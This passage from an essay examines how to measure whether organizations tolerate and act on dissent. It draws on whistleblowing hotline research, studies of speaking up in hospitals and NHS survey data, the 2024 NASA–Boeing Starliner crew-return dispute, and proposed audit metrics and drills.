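The number of reports is the easiest figure to collect, but it is hard to interpret by itself. A plant with 50 hazards whose staff report one in five will receive 10 reports, and so will a plant with 12 hazards whose staff report five in six. A low count, such as the ten or so filings a year at the US nuclear regulator, can reflect safe work, staff who think reporting is futile, or managers who fix their plans before anyone objects.

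Some executives treat a low number of reports as an achievement. In an article published by NAVEX (2018), a company that sells reporting systems, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch write that compliance officers told them many leadership teams had a "goal" of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees that the system exists. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

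### Busy hotlines and lawsuits

The largest study of reporting systems found that companies with more reports got into less legal trouble. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million employee reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose customers include over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The study classed companies as more active users if their staff filed more reports and included more information in them.

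Companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and lawsuits and to pay smaller sums, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption resource centre. The two researchers gave figures for lawsuits in *Harvard Business Review* in 2018. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system, roughly the difference between an average company and one with heavier use than five in six companies, was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements over three years.

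Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to get ahead of problems. The data fit that interpretation but don't establish it. Companies with more reports were also typically older and more profitable, so a well-run company might both advertise its hotline and treat people well enough that few of them sue. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but adjusting for the quality of the chief executive is much harder. Lawsuits can also fall because a company settles complaints quietly without correcting their causes.

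Other researchers can't easily check the result, because NAVEX gave Welch and Stubben only "limited, secure access" to its records, as Welch writes in NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*. NAVEX also profits from the conclusion. The reports concern matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, where an investigator can often establish what happened. An engineer who thinks a seal will fail in the cold is making a prediction, and nobody knows whether a heavily used hotline helps much with predictions. The study gives good reason not to treat a long list of reports as proof of a bad company, but it is weak evidence that installing a hotline prevents harm.

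### Suggestions managers accept

Ethan Burris came closer to measuring influence in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012). He distinguished *supportive* voice, which aims to preserve the way an organization does things, from *challenging* voice, which aims to change it. In one field study and two experiments, managers endorsed ideas less when employees used challenging voice, and rated those employees as worse performers. Managers also saw them as less loyal and more threatening, which helped explain the difference.

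Burris compared only people who had spoken up, so fear of speaking can't explain why some ideas did worse. The experiments also support a stronger conclusion about cause than the hotline data, because the researcher chose which kind of voice participants encountered. But the participants weren't making high-risk decisions, such as whether to launch a rocket, and a manager who endorses an idea may not carry it out. The results also don't show that managers were wrong to reject the challenging ideas.

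Dissent is nearly always challenging, so dissenters probably start at a disadvantage even with managers who let everyone talk. They could try to sound more supportive, for example by presenting a delay as a way to protect the launch. This may help, but it can also hide how serious the disagreement is. A rule requiring a reply to the evidence would make tone matter less, but Burris did not test one.

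### Training and confidence in hospitals

Hospitals have put more effort than most workplaces into teaching people to speak up. In 2020, Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed 14 studies of attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up in health care. Most of the attempts relied on education, such as workshops and simulations, and the results were mixed. Many of the studies asked staff how they felt or behaved, which can show whether they became more confident but not whether surgeons changed their decisions.

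In a randomized trial, Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) directly observed how about 70 practising anaesthesiologists behaved in a simulated operation in which colleagues did questionable things. Half attended a workshop on speaking up before the simulation and half attended it afterwards. The workshop alone made no significant difference to how they spoke up. A single session might not change the habits of experienced doctors, so longer training could do better. Even then, it would improve only the chance that someone who notices a danger speaks up.

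England's National Health Service (NHS) asks its staff about speaking and about its effect in separate questions. More than 760,000 people took part in autumn 2025, according to the NHS Staff Survey's *National Results*. The figures on concerns in general come from Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*, and those on unsafe clinical practice from Patient Safety Learning, a charity:

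| Subject of the concern | Feel safe or secure raising it | Confident that the organization would address it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that concerns them | 60.3% | 47.6% | 12.7 points |
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% | 15.6 points |

If everyone answered both questions about general concerns, at least 12.7 percent of respondents, or more than 95,000 people, felt safe speaking up but weren't confident that it would lead to anything. The true number is higher if some people were confident in their organization but didn't feel safe. Staff felt more secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, where ignoring a concern could kill a patient, than raising concerns in general, but the gap between feeling safe and being confident was wider.

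Both figures for general concerns fell from the year before, safety by 1.5 points and confidence by 1.9. NHS Providers, which represents NHS hospitals and other services, calls the decline worrying in *NHS Staff Survey results 2025*. A single year's fall may not be a trend, and Patient Safety Learning notes that answers about unsafe practice have been fairly stable for five years. After the previous survey, the National Guardian's Office had already said in *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) that confidence had plateaued, and warned that people would go silent if they stopped trusting that speaking up leads to action.

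The survey separates tolerance from expected influence better than any of the other studies, because the same people answered questions about both. But it measures only beliefs. Respondents who aren't confident may have seen managers ignore warnings, or may not know what happened after warnings were raised. The "not confident" group also includes people who chose a neutral answer. Researchers could test whether the doubts are justified by following a sample of concerns and recording what each one changed.

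### The argument over Starliner

NASA's 2024 decision about how to bring two astronauts home is a useful test because it turned out well and investigators later described the arguments behind it.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024 in Starliner, a capsule Boeing built for NASA's Commercial Crew Program. It was the capsule's first crewed flight. As Starliner approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should return in Starliner or wait for a capsule from SpaceX, the program's other supplier.

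Inverse's *Inside tension between NASA, Boeing over Starliner's return* quotes the program's manager, Steve Stich, as saying afterwards that "the teams were very split." NASA managers hear and reconcile any formal dissents at an agency-level flight readiness review. When rumours of such dissents spread that summer, officials replied that there was nothing to dissent from because there was no agreed plan yet, according to The Space Review. At the review on 24 August, every NASA organization polled favoured bringing Starliner back empty, according to Ken Bowersox, who chaired it (SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA*, 2024). The final poll therefore contained no dissents, even though the teams had argued for weeks.

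Starliner landed safely in September without its crew. The Space Review's *We failed them* explains that another thruster failed during the descent, leaving one whose loss would have killed anyone aboard. Wilmore and Williams came home with SpaceX in March 2025. Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* says that NASA's outside safety advisers, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, commended the agency's handling of the mission in their report on 2024.

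The investigators' report, which NASA released on 19 February 2026, is much more critical. They interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Several described yelling in meetings, and one called the working environment "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) also describes people berating safety engineers while on mute and ignoring dissenting views. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

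The meetings also had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one decided how the crew would return. Technical teams said they lacked time to study the data. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* reports that overlapping roles left it unclear who had authority over what. According to a passage quoted by Roberto (2026), staff thought the program's leaders had taken a position before hearing everyone, and this led to silence. Matters improved later in the mission, according to the same passage, after Boeing changed some key people.

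Tolerance was therefore poor, but the doubters still got the safer option. One reason is that NASA said the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. The experts' doubt was thus enough to keep the crew off the capsule, much as a hold would, without proof that the thrusters would fail. There was also time to argue, because the capsule was docked to a station where the crew could live, and SpaceX offered another way home. The engineers who worried about Columbia's wing had much less time and no rescue craft waiting.

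This case is a counterexample to the claim that dissent can't change a decision unless it is tolerated. The hostility may still have done harm, since nobody knows what the people who went silent would have said, or whether NASA would have decided sooner in calmer meetings. Dissent also may not have settled the matter. NASA was running thruster tests on the ground, and the results might have ruled out a crewed return even if nobody had dissented.

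The decision to launch went worse. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat, but NASA accepted the risk. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA staff, Administrator Isaacman (2026) blames a hands-off contract that left the agency knowing too little about the capsule. Witnesses also believed that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. A propulsion flaw that reduced the capsule's ability to leave orbit safely had existed since early in its development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight, so nobody could have raised it through a dissent procedure before then.

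The program then investigated itself. NASA didn't declare a Type A mishap, its most serious category, even though the damage was more than 100 times the $2 million threshold, partly out of concern for Starliner's reputation. In December 2025, the safety panel that had commended NASA argued that an early declaration would have made it much clearer who would decide on the crew's return.

Isaacman was criticizing decisions by his predecessors, and he had flown twice with SpaceX, so he wasn't a neutral judge of Boeing's capsule. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office. Their interviews also have a weakness, because people who remember an argument after learning how it ended may exaggerate how clearly they saw the danger at the time.

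By June 2026, NASA had revised the program's rules on who does what during missions, and both organizations had changed leaders, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that no astronauts will fly on Starliner until 2028, so the changes won't face a comparable test before then.

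### What an outsider could ask for

An investigation like NASA's takes months and usually follows a failure. A regulator, director or journalist who wants to know sooner whether an organization's dissent system works could ask for five figures every year:

| Measure | How managers could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first written objection to a reasoned answer | Send an empty reply quickly, or start the clock late | Ask how many answers came before the decision took effect, and read a sample |
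| Share of objections that changed something | Count trivial edits as changes | Have outsiders rate each objection and each change |
| Dissenters' careers after three years | Keep them employed but give them dull work, or pay them to leave quietly | Compare their pay, promotions and projects with those of similar colleagues, including people who left |
| Holds used, with their length and who lifted them | Label routine pauses as holds | Ask what changed before each hold ended |
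| Gap between staff who feel safe to speak and staff who expect action | Press people to give good answers, or reword the questions | Have an outside body ask the same questions every year |

The share of objections that led to changes is informative only if someone has judged how good the objections were. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 objections and changes 20 decisions in response. Outside experts read the objections without knowing the outcomes and rate 30 as strong. If 15 of the strong objections and 5 of the weak ones led to changes, the success rates are 50 and 7 percent, and the quality of an objection clearly matters. If the same 20 changes came from 6 strong objections and 14 weak ones, both rates are 20 percent, and managers did no better than chance at picking out the strong objections.

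An organization needs to track dissenters' careers for three years because quiet retaliation is slow. A manager who resents an objection can wait for the next round of promotions or the next reorganization. But the numbers will often be too small to interpret. If 5 of 10 dissenters have left after three years, compared with 30 percent of similar colleagues, there is about a 15 percent probability of seeing at least that many departures by chance. If 20 of 40 have left, the probability is less than 1 percent. Small organizations could pool their figures through an auditor.

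A year without holds is as ambiguous as a year without reports, but a drill can reveal more. With the board's permission, an auditor could remove an important test result from a release file and see whether anyone objects, how long the objection takes to reach the person who approves the release, and whether that person stops it. The auditor would restore the result before the release, so nobody outside the organization would be at risk. A drill tests the whole process, from noticing a problem to stopping a release, and unlike in most real disputes, the auditor knows that the objection is right.

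Drills have drawbacks too. Employees may resent being tricked, or assume that a real gap in a file is another drill. Telling everyone that drills happen, but not when, would reduce some of the resentment. If managers learn the date, they will be unusually attentive that week, and the drill won't show how they normally respond. A missing page is also easier to spot than a bad argument, so a laboratory could pass every drill and still handle disputed judgments badly.
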